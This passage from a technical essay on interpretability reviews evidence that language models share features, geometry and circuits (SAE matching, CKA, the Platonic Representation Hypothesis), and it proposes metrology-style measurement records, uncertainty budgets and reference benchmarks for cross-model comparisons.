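Gurnee and colleagues also studied the neurons' weights and identified some likely roles, such as turning off an attention head or making the next-token prediction less certain. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five GPT-2 models, reports that more than 80 percent of universal neurons remained universal at later training checkpoints, and that deleting them significantly increased the loss. The deletions show that the neurons contribute to each model's performance. To show that two of them have the same causal role, a researcher would also need to check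 that deleting each one changes the same predictions, because two deletions can raise the average loss equally while worsening different predictions. Neither study tests whether the models have the same overall geometry or run the same algorithm.

### Matching SAE feature spaces

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether two models that have latents for similar concepts also have similar geometric relations among those latents. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own, and compared the decoder vectors of the paired latents in two ways.

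Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of latents in each model and correlates the two lists. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first drops directions with little variance, then finds the weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other and averages those correlations. SVCCA tolerates more differences between the models because it can stretch some directions and shrink others, which would change the distances that RSA compares.

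For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. These scores are clear evidence that the paired latents have related geometry, but the low RSA score means that the distances between latents agree only loosely.

The scores also cover only a selected group of latent pairs. Lan and colleagues removed latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, kept only pairs that shared a top token, and removed cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20 percent of the pairs remained. They disclose this and claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar. However, random pairing is a weak null here because it re-pairs the selected latents without repeating the selection. A stricter null would shuffle one model's texts and then repeat the search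 and filters.

Rare latents make the selection problem worse. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens to pair latents from dictionaries of 16,384. If one latent from each model is active only once in the sample, and on the same token, their correlation is 1, even though they could be responding to unrelated properties of that token.

The size of the group also affects the score expected by chance. In a comparison of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 228 latents for time had an SVCCA score of 0.59, and 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83. Random pairing within each group gave 0.05 for time and 0.15 for emotions, because high correlations are more likely to occur by chance in a small group. The raw scores alone therefore don't show that emotions are more universal than time.

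Lan and colleagues also report that latent pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03, which is a good reason to separate the claim about inputs from the claim about geometry. Their main results are evidence of similar geometry for selected latents in models with the same tokenizer. They did not intervene on the latents, so the study did not test causal roles or algorithms.

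### A transformer and a Mamba model

*Towards Universality* matched features in Pythia and Mamba, and it includes a comparison within one model, which many studies lack. The team trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. For each Pythia latent, they found the most correlated Mamba latent across a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another random seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

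| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.81 |
| Pythia's training seed and the SAE | 0.76 |
| Architecture, training and the SAE | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAE on the same model lowers the best correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.81, which is about three quarters of the total drop to 0.74. Changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more than changing Pythia's seed does. *Towards Universality* is therefore strong evidence that most latents in these two models respond to similar inputs.

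The small average gap of 0.02 may understate the effect of changing the architecture. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia latent had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and a larger search can only raise the best correlation. The difference between the two correlations also varied across latents, ranging from −0.22 to 0.14 for the middle 90 percent.

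The latents that matched best, with correlations near 1, typically responded to a single token, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two latents can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Pythia and this Mamba model use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, so a latent that detects one common token could have a counterpart in almost any model trained that way. The neuron comparison, which found almost no similarity, doesn't control for this possibility. A better null would be to search for the same latents in the token embeddings alone.

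The team also tested the claim about algorithms. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a language model usually predicts "Potter" next. In transformers, one attention head first adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Potter" contains the information that "Harry" came before it. At the second "Harry", another head attends to a token that followed "Harry" and copies it. Researchers call this an induction circuit.

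To find Mamba's version, the team replaced activations along chosen paths through the model and measured the effect on the logit of the correct token. Mamba's recurrent state in layer 17 mattered most. A short convolution, which mixes neighboring tokens, combines "Harry" and "Potter" and writes the result into that state. Mamba does this one token late, at the word after "Potter".

Whether the two models use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. "Store each token with the one before it, then look it up" describes both models, but a description that also specifies where each model stores the pair fits only one of them. The team made the comparison by inspection and acknowledge that they didn't quantify the similarity. The comparison supports a universal algorithm for one simple task at a fairly general level of description, but it doesn't show that the matched latents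 have equal causal effects.

### What CKA measures

Studies of geometry often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher gives both models the same n inputs and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same shape, and 0 means that no coordinate of one correlates with any coordinate of the other. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so the arbitrary choices of coordinates and units in the residual stream don't affect it. It also works for models of different widths.

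CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose four inputs have activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) in model A, and (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, −1) and (−10, 1) in model B. The first coordinates agree perfectly and the second are uncorrelated, but CKA is 0.9999. If the first coordinates were ±1 instead of ±10, CKA would be 0.5. CKA can therefore be high even when two models disagree completely about a feature that adds little variance, including one that a model depends on. Massive activations can affect CKA in the same way as they affect explained variance.

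CKA can also be high for unrelated data. If both models have d coordinates filled with independent random numbers of equal variance, CKA is about d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. With 4,096 coordinates, CKA is 0.80 for 1,024 inputs and falls to 0.04 only at about 100,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline is usually lower, but no single score indicates similarity in every study.

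Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a general correction. They shuffle which input belongs to which row in one model, recompute the score many times and find the threshold τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max((score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.85 is corrected to 0.25 if τ is 0.80, but to 0.83 if τ is 0.10. When researchers report the best of many layer pairs, the correction repeats that search for each shuffle, which removes the advantage deeper models get from having more pairs.

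### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as AI models improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence was a nearest-neighbor score like the one Wolfram and Schein used. For 1,024 captioned images, they compared each image's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA.

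Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) argues that even the neighbor score captures only broad categories. The ten nearest neighbors make up about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024 captioned images, and two models may agree on them because the collection has nothing closer. For a photo of a car, both may pick other vehicles. With millions of images, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

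Enlarging the collection to 15 million items reduced the overlap from 0.135 to 0.008, but the overlap stayed stable when the neighborhoods were also enlarged to 1 percent of the collection. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, kept far more of their agreement in the same test, so the score alone doesn't explain the fall. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, but it is weak support for a shared representation.

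The trend toward greater similarity in more capable models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that similarity to a vision model leveled off as scores on reasoning benchmarks rose. The trend partly continued for two older measures of language ability.

Their controls are more relevant to comparing language models than their main result. Six language models from different families processed descriptions of images. Within each category of image, the models' rankings of which descriptions were most alike had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is strong evidence that language models arrange this kind of text similarly. A simple baseline, such as distances based on word counts, would make the result more informative, because descriptions that share many words may be close in any model.

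The result may not extend to other texts. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly on the full pattern of distances between sentences but less on each sentence's neighbors. It also warns that agreement on natural text may disappear when researchers change a sentence's meaning or form in controlled ways.

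The best recent case for the hypothesis comes from models trained to match different views of the same thing. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer a proof for such models and a formula that predicted how well 85 new training runs would align, about as accurately as repeating each run with another seed. Their method reached the same alignment with 21.6 million training samples as next-token prediction did with 900 million. A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), disputes one of the proofs. The training results don't depend on that proof, but they are better evidence about how to make models align than about whether ordinary language models already do.

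All of these studies concern geometry. They do not establish whether any particular feature has the same causal role in two models, or whether the models run the same algorithm.

### Similar representations, different reasoning?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tried to connect geometry with what models do. They gave 14 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and later added two larger models. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of the question.

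Researchers divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but reason about them differently.

The difference is large and appeared in nearly every pair, but it doesn't establish that the models reason differently. CKA can fall because one model stretches some directions more than the other does, even if both run the same algorithm. Late layers also prepare the next token, so the models' different vocabularies could contribute to the difference. Wolfram and Schein compared the best-matching layers using a neighbor score and found similar agreement at all depths. Usama and Chang's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, since they also report a CKA of 0.917 for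 deep layers.

More surprisingly, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 in their null comparison, while trained models had 0.612. If that is right, training made these models less alike, and much of the similarity that other studies report could come from the transformer design and the shared input text. However, the 0.612 is puzzling because the same trained models scored between 0.83 and 0.90 in another part of the study. With only 800 inputs and thousands of coordinates, CKA can also be high for unrelated data. The result is a good reason to include random models in every such study, but it is not enough to conclude that training makes models less alike.

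Usama and Chang also report that models were more similar on questions most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). In mathematics, however, they were less similar on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest arithmetic allows fewer correct methods, but they chose this explanation after seeing the data and say it needs a separate test.

The last experiment tests whether information shared by models affects their answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66 percent of the time on other models, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Removing the information the probe used changed only 1.5 percent of the answers, or 5.5 percent in a larger test. Usama and Chang infer that models share this information but barely use it.

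This intervention is a weak test of whether shared features matter. The probe predicts whether a model will be right, which is different from the information the model needs to be right, such as the facts in a science question. A probe with two outcomes also has only one weight vector, so the intervention may have removed a single direction among thousands. The study provides evidence of similar geometry in the earlier layers, but it tests the causal role of only one unusual feature and doesn't directly test whether the models run the same algorithm.

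### The case for universality and the case for doubt

There is a good general reason to expect universal features. Language models learn the same task from overlapping text, and any model that predicts text well has to keep track of properties such as language, topic and grammar. Two such models will probably represent many of the same properties, whatever their architecture. The small effect of replacing Pythia with Mamba fits this explanation.

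Successful transfer is the most persuasive evidence, because applying a tool to another model tests a prediction that can fail. Probes from the common space of four models also worked in OLMo-2-7B, which shows that the models encode the same properties in corresponding ways. The sycophancy vector translated from Llama also steered Qwen. This supports the stronger claim of a shared causal role, though for few concepts and only one pair of models.

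The main reason for doubt is that most of the matching evidence comes from searches for the best match. With a million tokens and units that are often active, a search through hundreds of thousands of unrelated units would rarely find a correlation above 0.01, so selection alone can't produce an average of 0.74 under those conditions. Selection is a more serious concern when samples are small, when latents are rarely active, or when researchers discard most pairs before measuring how similar the rest are.

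A stronger objection is that universal features may only reflect shared token statistics. The word "the" is frequent in English text, so units that detect it will correlate in any two models, even if the models have little else in common. SAEs can also find such patterns in a language model that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, although few of the latents reappeared across seeds. Universal features are more interesting if they remain after researchers remove everything that token identity explains.

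The studies also cover few independent models. Usama and Chang's 14 models form 91 pairs, but four of the models are from the Qwen 2.5 series and three from the Gemma family, so the pairs amount to far fewer than 91 independent tests. Lan and colleagues compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. *Towards Universality* changed the architecture but kept the training text and tokenizer the same. These results can't yet distinguish features that any good model of language would learn from features that models learn because their developers use similar web text and designs.

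## What would a traceable cross-model measurement record?

Suppose a paper reports that one model separates happy texts from sad ones more clearly than another. To check this, a second team needs to know which vectors the first team read, what it divided them by, and how much the result changes with different texts. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have an agreed format for recording this information. But most parts of such a record already exist, and metrologists have long combined similar parts into records that outsiders can audit.

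### Eleven fields

A usable record could have the eleven fields below. The last column lists what researchers can already draw on, but the combination of fields is a proposal.

| Field | What to record | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The claim the number should support, and the largest useful uncertainty | Target uncertainties in metrology |
| Site | An equation for the vector | Equations in model papers and source code; hook points |
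| Model revision | The identifier of the exact weight files | Version identifiers on Hugging Face |
| Software and weight processing | Library versions; any folding or centring | Version numbers; nnterp's automatic tests |
| Precision | Number format of the weights and the arithmetic | Defaults in model configuration files |
| Text and tokens | Texts, formatting, positions read, tokens left out | String alignment for different tokenizers |
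| Depth rule | How the team paired the layers, and when it decided | Several rules, none of them standard |
| Coordinates and scale | What the team divided by, and which coordinate changes alter the result | Known symmetries of common architectures |
| Conversion | The map between models and its error on new texts, or "none" | Stitching maps and shared dictionaries |
| Baseline | The score when the claim is false | Shuffled labels, random directions, random weights |
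| Uncertainty | Each component, correlations, and the multiplier k | Uncertainty budgets in metrology |

The first field determines how much care the others need. JCGM's *target measurement uncertainty* is an upper limit that people choose based on how they will use the result.

Software should be able to read the record too. *Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using PROV, a web standard that links objects, the activities that produced them, and the people or programs responsible. In its example, a national laboratory measures one object with its primary standard and with an independent control standard, then repeats both measurements much later to check that the primary standard still works properly. An interpretability team could similarly store the activations of a few fixed texts and recompute them after every software update.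 This would probably have exposed the change in Transformers 4.54 that silently dropped texts from an average.

### Sentiment in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B

The next table fills in the record for a projection on a sentiment direction. The layer counts are real, but the experiment and all its results are made up for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How clearly does each model separate positive from negative film reviews halfway through its layers? The standard uncertainty of the difference should be at most 0.3. |
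| Site | Residual stream x₁₆ in Llama (after layer 8 of 16) and x₂₆ in Gemma (after layer 13 of 26) |
| Model revision | Base versions, with the identifier of each set of weight files |
| Software and weight processing | Transformers and nnterp, with version numbers; no folding or centring |
| Precision | 32-bit weights and arithmetic |
| Text and tokens | 2,000 labelled reviews to find the direction and 400 others to test it, half of them positive; "Overall, the film was" after each review; reading at "was"; beginning-of-text marker but no chat formatting |
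| Depth rule | Same fraction of depth, chosen before the measurement |
| Coordinates and scale | Gap between average projections, divided by their spread; unaffected by rotation or uniform rescaling |
| Conversion | None; the same labelled reviews define a direction in each model |
| Baseline | Between −0.3 and 0.3 with shuffled training labels; 1.5 for a classifier that only counts words |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma |

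The team finds each direction by training a linear classifier to tell positive from negative reviews. It first divides the activations by their median length, so that the model's arbitrary scale doesn't affect training. It also uses plain gradient descent, because Adam could make the direction depend on the choice of coordinates. The reported quantity is the separation

S = (m₊ − m₋)/s

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the positive and negative test reviews, and s is the typical standard deviation within each group. The table shows the projections at the models' original scales.

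| Illustrative reading | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average for positive reviews, m₊ | 0.97 | 1,480 |
| Average for negative reviews, m₋ | −0.65 | 430 |
| Spread within a group, s | 0.60 | 500 |
| Separation, S | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The raw gap is about 650 times larger in Gemma, but Llama has the larger separation. Both models beat the word-counting classifier, so their activations seem to contain more information than a count of happy and sad words. The separation doesn't measure how much either model uses this information.

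### A small uncertainty budget

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), Adel, Bilson and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory say that a measurement is incomplete without a stated uncertainty. An uncertainty budget lists the sources of uncertainty and explains how the team combined them. JCGM recommends that the budget also include any covariances, which describe how errors in different quantities vary together.

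| Source (illustrative values) | Llama | Gemma | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling | 0.14 | 0.12 | Resample the 400 test reviews |
| Direction estimation | 0.20 | 0.25 | Resample the 2,000 training reviews and refit |
| Seed | 0.05 | 0.06 | Refit with other random starting weights and another order of reviews |
| Combined | 0.25 | 0.28 | Combine in quadrature |

With n test reviews per group and roughly bell-shaped projections, the variance from prompt sampling is about 2/n + S²/(4n). For Llama, with n = 200 and S = 2.7, this gives a standard uncertainty of 0.14. Combining in quadrature means adding the squares and taking the square root, which is appropriate when the errors are independent:

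√(0.14² + 0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.25

The seed matters little here because a linear classifier reaches nearly the same solution from any starting point, but it could matter much more for an SAE. In Chanin's comparison of four similar SAE variants, a different variant ranked first with each seed on several benchmark scores. The budget also leaves out the language models' own seeds, so its results apply only to these two released sets of weights, not to Llama and Gemma designs in general.

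The two separations differ by 0.6. If their errors are independent, the largest compatible difference for k = 2 is

2 · √(0.25² + 0.28²) = 0.75

so the results are compatible. But the errors are probably not independent, because both models read the same reviews. An unusually easy set of test reviews would raise both separations. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021) explains that positive covariance lowers the uncertainty of a difference. If the correlation r between the errors is 0.5, the limit becomes

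2 · √(0.25² + 0.28² − 2 · 0.5 · 0.25 · 0.28) = 0.53

and the results are no longer compatible. The team can estimate this correlation by giving both models the same resampled reviews and recording how the difference varies.

The depth rule can reverse the decision again. Suppose Gemma's separation ranges from 1.7 to 2.5 over layers 11 to 15, while Llama's hardly changes near layer 8. If the question is about "the middle of the model" and not exactly half depth, any value in Gemma's range is a reasonable answer. Treating these values as equally likely adds a definitional uncertainty of 0.4/√3 = 0.23. The standard uncertainty of the difference rises from 0.27 to 0.35, and the limit rises to 0.70. The results are compatible again, but the standard uncertainty now exceeds its target of 0.3.

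A multiplier of 2 is also appropriate only if the team repeated each step many times. Chanin estimated the noise in each benchmark score from only five runs, so the right multiplier for a 95 percent test was 2.78.

Strictly speaking, the separations in Llama and Gemma are separate measurands, like the lengths of two rods, so the compatibility formula can only test whether their values differ by more than their uncertainties explain. It can't test whether the two directions represent the same feature.

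### Where does the chain end?

The traceability chain for Llama's result has two branches:

- separation ← projections ← direction ← labelled reviews ← reviewers' star ratings
- projections ← activations ← weight files, texts and code

The first branch ends in human judgments, and some reviewers give high ratings to films they describe harshly. The budget above does not include the resulting label errors. The second branch ends in files that another team can copy exactly, so it adds almost no uncertainty.

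*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) uses a balance to show how such errors pass along a chain. If a laboratory corrects its balance using a 100.0 g standard that really weighs 99.9 g, each corrected result is 0.1 g too high. The difference between two masses measured on that balance is still right, because both have the same error. Label errors may likewise partly cancel when two models use the same reviews, but only to the extent that they affect both separations equally.

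No unit of feature strength exists, so neither branch leads to one. The separation is a ratio, so the models' internal units cancel, but its value still depends on the choice of reviews. Researchers who want comparable readings therefore have to choose another reference, and there are at least three candidates.

One candidate is the effect on the output, measured in nats, the units of a natural logarithm. A researcher could give the model the prompt "Overall, the film was", shift the activation by a fixed multiple of its normal sentiment variation, and record the change in ln(p_good/p_bad), where p_good and p_bad are the probabilities that the next word is "good" or "bad". If the change is 0.9 nats in Llama and 0.3 in Gemma, the odds of "good" over "bad" have risen by factors of 2.5 and 1.35. This is the only candidate that already has a common unit, since a nat means the same in every model.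 But it measures how much the model uses sentiment for this prediction, which may be very little even if the model represents sentiment clearly. The effect also depends on the prompt and on the rule for choosing the shift. And the classifier's direction may be poor for steering, so the record would need a second direction.

Another option is a reference procedure, like the one that defines enzyme activity in blood. Everyone would use the same reviews, classifier and depth rule, and report the result as "separation by procedure P". Researchers could start doing this now. But the number would have no meaning beyond the procedure, and a procedure that suits one architecture may be biased against another.

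The third is a reference artefact. For example, the World Health Organization has assigned vaccines International Units, which lie outside any system of units (JCGM, *reference material*). Interpretability researchers could similarly publish a frozen model and sentiment direction, declare its response to a fixed set of reviews to be 100 units, and convert other models' readings to that scale. Unlike a vaccine, a computer file doesn't decay or run out. But every result would be affected by the artefact's peculiarities and the error of the conversion. SharedSAE's frozen dictionary, to which researchers can attach new models, is perhaps the closest existing candidate.

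For now, a reference procedure with the output effect reported beside it seems the most practical choice. Using a reference artefact instead would require much better evidence that conversions preserve strength as well as direction.

### Models with known mechanisms

Calibration requires cases with known answers. In metrology, a reference material can supply them if it is uniform and stable enough for the purpose. JCGM's definition of a reference material covers classifications as well as quantities, and one of its examples is DNA with a specified sequence. A transformer with a known circuit is similar, because a researcher can check whether a tool finds the circuit.

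Tracr compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so the programmer knows which algorithm the model runs. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that these compiled models are too unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, in which features share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions.

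InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that learned to implement known circuits. For 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues started from a program compiled with Tracr and assigned each of its components to a component of a new transformer. They then trained the new model on three goals at once:

1. It gives the right answers.
2. Replacing an assigned component's activation with its value from another input changes the output just as the same replacement does in the compiled model.
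3. Replacing the activation of any unassigned component leaves the answer right.

They added the third goal. Without it, components outside the intended circuit could still perform part of the computation, so the "known" circuit would be wrong. They trained the 16 main models until they met the second and third goals on every validation example. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, and unassigned components may still contribute a constant.

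Tests on these models can distinguish between tools that earlier tests could not. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which searches for a circuit by testing interventions one at a time, outperformed a version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version that averages gradients along the path was competitive. However, each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so InterpBench is a poor reference material for SAEs.

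For SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, skip the transformer and generate artificial activations:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Each d_i is a known feature direction in a 768-dimensional space, c_i is the feature's strength (usually zero), and b is a constant. Some features are much more common than others. Some can occur only with a parent feature, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and some exclude each other. The activations have an average length of 28, to match a layer of Pythia-160M.

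The best SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information needed for better detection was present. One design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, this design explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

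A reference material can also expose a faulty score. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features and ran an artificial version of SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal on it. The original test trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher deletes the latents tied to gender. On the artificial version, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Researchers could not have discovered this on a language model because its true features are unknown.

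JCGM allows a reference material to be used for either calibration or quality control in a given measurement, but not both. Interpretability researchers could adopt this rule directly. A team that tunes its circuit finder on 20 InterpBench models should therefore test it on others.

### Commutability

A tool that works on a reference material may still fail on the things people want to measure. Clinical chemists call a reference material commutable if it rules this out. Miller's *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (2019) defines commutability to mean that equal amounts of the measurand in the reference material and in patients' samples produce the same response in different measuring systems.

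Suppose two procedures both give 5.0 for a patient's blood sample. For a processed reference serum with a true value of 5.0, the first procedure gives 5.0 but the second gives 4.0, because the processing interferes with the second procedure. If the laboratory calibrates the second procedure to the serum by multiplying its results by 1.25, its result for the patient becomes 6.25 and no longer matches the first procedure's 5.0.

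Tracr models could mislead researchers in the same way. A tool that assigns a component to the circuit whenever its activation isn't zero could do well on a compiled model, where unused components are often exactly zero. In a trained model, almost every component has some activity, so the tool would select nearly all of them.

Researchers can test commutability without knowing the true circuits of trained models. IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* (2021) compares the relation between two procedures' results on the reference material with the relation between their results on ordinary samples. Researchers could run two circuit finders on InterpBench and on ordinary trained models, then plot one tool's scores against the other's. If the InterpBench models fall on a different line from the trained models, InterpBench is unsuitable for calibrating those tools. Even if they fall on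 the same line, both tools could be wrong about the trained models.

In a related test, Gupta and colleagues used ACDC at various thresholds to choose components for 11 tasks, replaced the rejected components with their average outputs, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Results for InterpBench models correlated more closely with results for ordinarily trained models than results for Tracr models did. This is good evidence that InterpBench is the better reference material for ACDC. However, the ordinarily trained models were also trained on these small tasks, so they still differ greatly from a language model.

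The evidence for SynthSAEBench is more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduce several patterns known from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs learning better latents but reconstructing less accurately. Agreement on a few known patterns only loosely supports their conclusion that performance on the benchmark transfers to real models. How well a tool appears to work can also depend on the artificial data used to test it. In Chanin's later tests, the rank correlation between the bias-removal score and true SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data, although part of that range may be noise.

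Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable, but random feature directions could make some problems harder than they are in real models, so failing the benchmark is a strong warning but doesn't prove that the SAE would fail on a real model.

### Key comparisons

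National laboratories check each other through key comparisons. *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) rules for these comparisons. One laboratory, the pilot, writes a protocol, and the laboratories then measure the same object or samples from a common source. The protocol lists the main sources of uncertainty, but each laboratory can use its own method, because the purpose is to compare what the laboratories can do independently.

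Several rules prevent participants from adjusting their results to fit. The pilot leaves out any value that lacks a complete uncertainty budget. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors without revealing the size or sign of the anomaly. A laboratory generally can't withdraw a bad result unless something outside its own work caused it, such as damage to the object.

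The pilot then calculates a reference value and each laboratory's deviation from it, normally using a method the protocol fixed in advance. The deviation and its uncertainty, at about 95 percent confidence, make up the degree of equivalence. Suppose the reference value is 2.5 and a laboratory reports 2.9. If the uncertainty of the deviation is 0.3, the deviation of 0.4 exceeds its uncertainty, and the laboratory has probably overlooked a source of error.

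Interpretability groups could run a similar comparison in four rounds:

1. The pilot sends out weights, texts and a written record, but no code. Each group reports the median stream length at the stated site. The results should be almost identical, so a discrepancy would reveal a coding mistake or a gap in the record.
2. Each group finds a sentiment direction in the same model with its own texts and method. The spread of the separations on common test reviews shows how much the choice of laboratory matters, which no single group's budget can.
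3. The pilot sends two models that compute the same function, one with rescaled and relabelled coordinates, without revealing the relation. A group that reports different separations has used a measure that depends on arbitrary coordinates.
4. Each group compares features in two separately trained models. The pilot includes some pairs with known answers, such as a trained model and one with random weights.

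Groups would not have to ship a fragile object to each other, and measuring models of this size would take little compute. A more serious difficulty is that most groups would probably use the same few libraries, so their results could agree because of a shared error. At least one group should write its own code from the equations.

There may also be no sensible reference value in the second and fourth rounds, since a majority of groups could favor a poor method. In exceptional cases, BIPM's rules let a committee skip the reference value and report how closely each pair of laboratories agrees. A first attempt should be classed as a pilot study, a BIPM category that helps a new field decide what to measure and doesn't normally count as proof of a laboratory's competence.

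### Objections to standardization

A full measurement record is worth the effort mainly when someone claims that two models differ or agree. A person looking at activations for an afternoon shouldn't have to write an uncertainty budget, and a long form would discourage the quick, odd experiments that lead to new ideas. Software could fill in the revision, library versions and precision automatically, so most of the extra work would go into the question, baseline and uncertainty. Nobody has yet shown that such records improve interpretability research, so they should be tried on a few published comparisons before anyone requires them.

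A more serious worry is that fixed definitions could entrench poor concepts. SAEBench provides some evidence for this. It became the usual test suite for SAEs, although two of its scores can fall as training continues, so anyone optimizing those scores would have been working in the wrong direction. But Chanin could demonstrate the fault only because the scores had precise public definitions. A poor concept can survive longer when it is vague, because nobody can show that it fails.

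The risk is greatest if everyone starts optimizing for one definition. Researchers can reduce it by giving each measurand a version number, saving enough data to recalculate old results under a new definition, and allowing competing procedures. They can standardize the record without agreeing on what a feature is.

The last objection is that behavioral tests may be enough. A company that wants to know which model classifies film reviews better should give both models film reviews and count the mistakes. The separation of 2.7 doesn't help with that decision. Chanin also cites several studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, so a measurement isn't trustworthy just because it is taken inside the model.

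Internal measurements are more useful when nobody knows which behavior to test, or when two models give the same answers for different reasons. Even then, researchers should check them against behavior where they can, which is one reason to report effects in nats. Behavioral tests need much of the same record, because a model's accuracy can also change with the model revision, chat formatting, numerical precision and choice of texts. Two accuracy figures reported without these details may be no more comparable than two projections.
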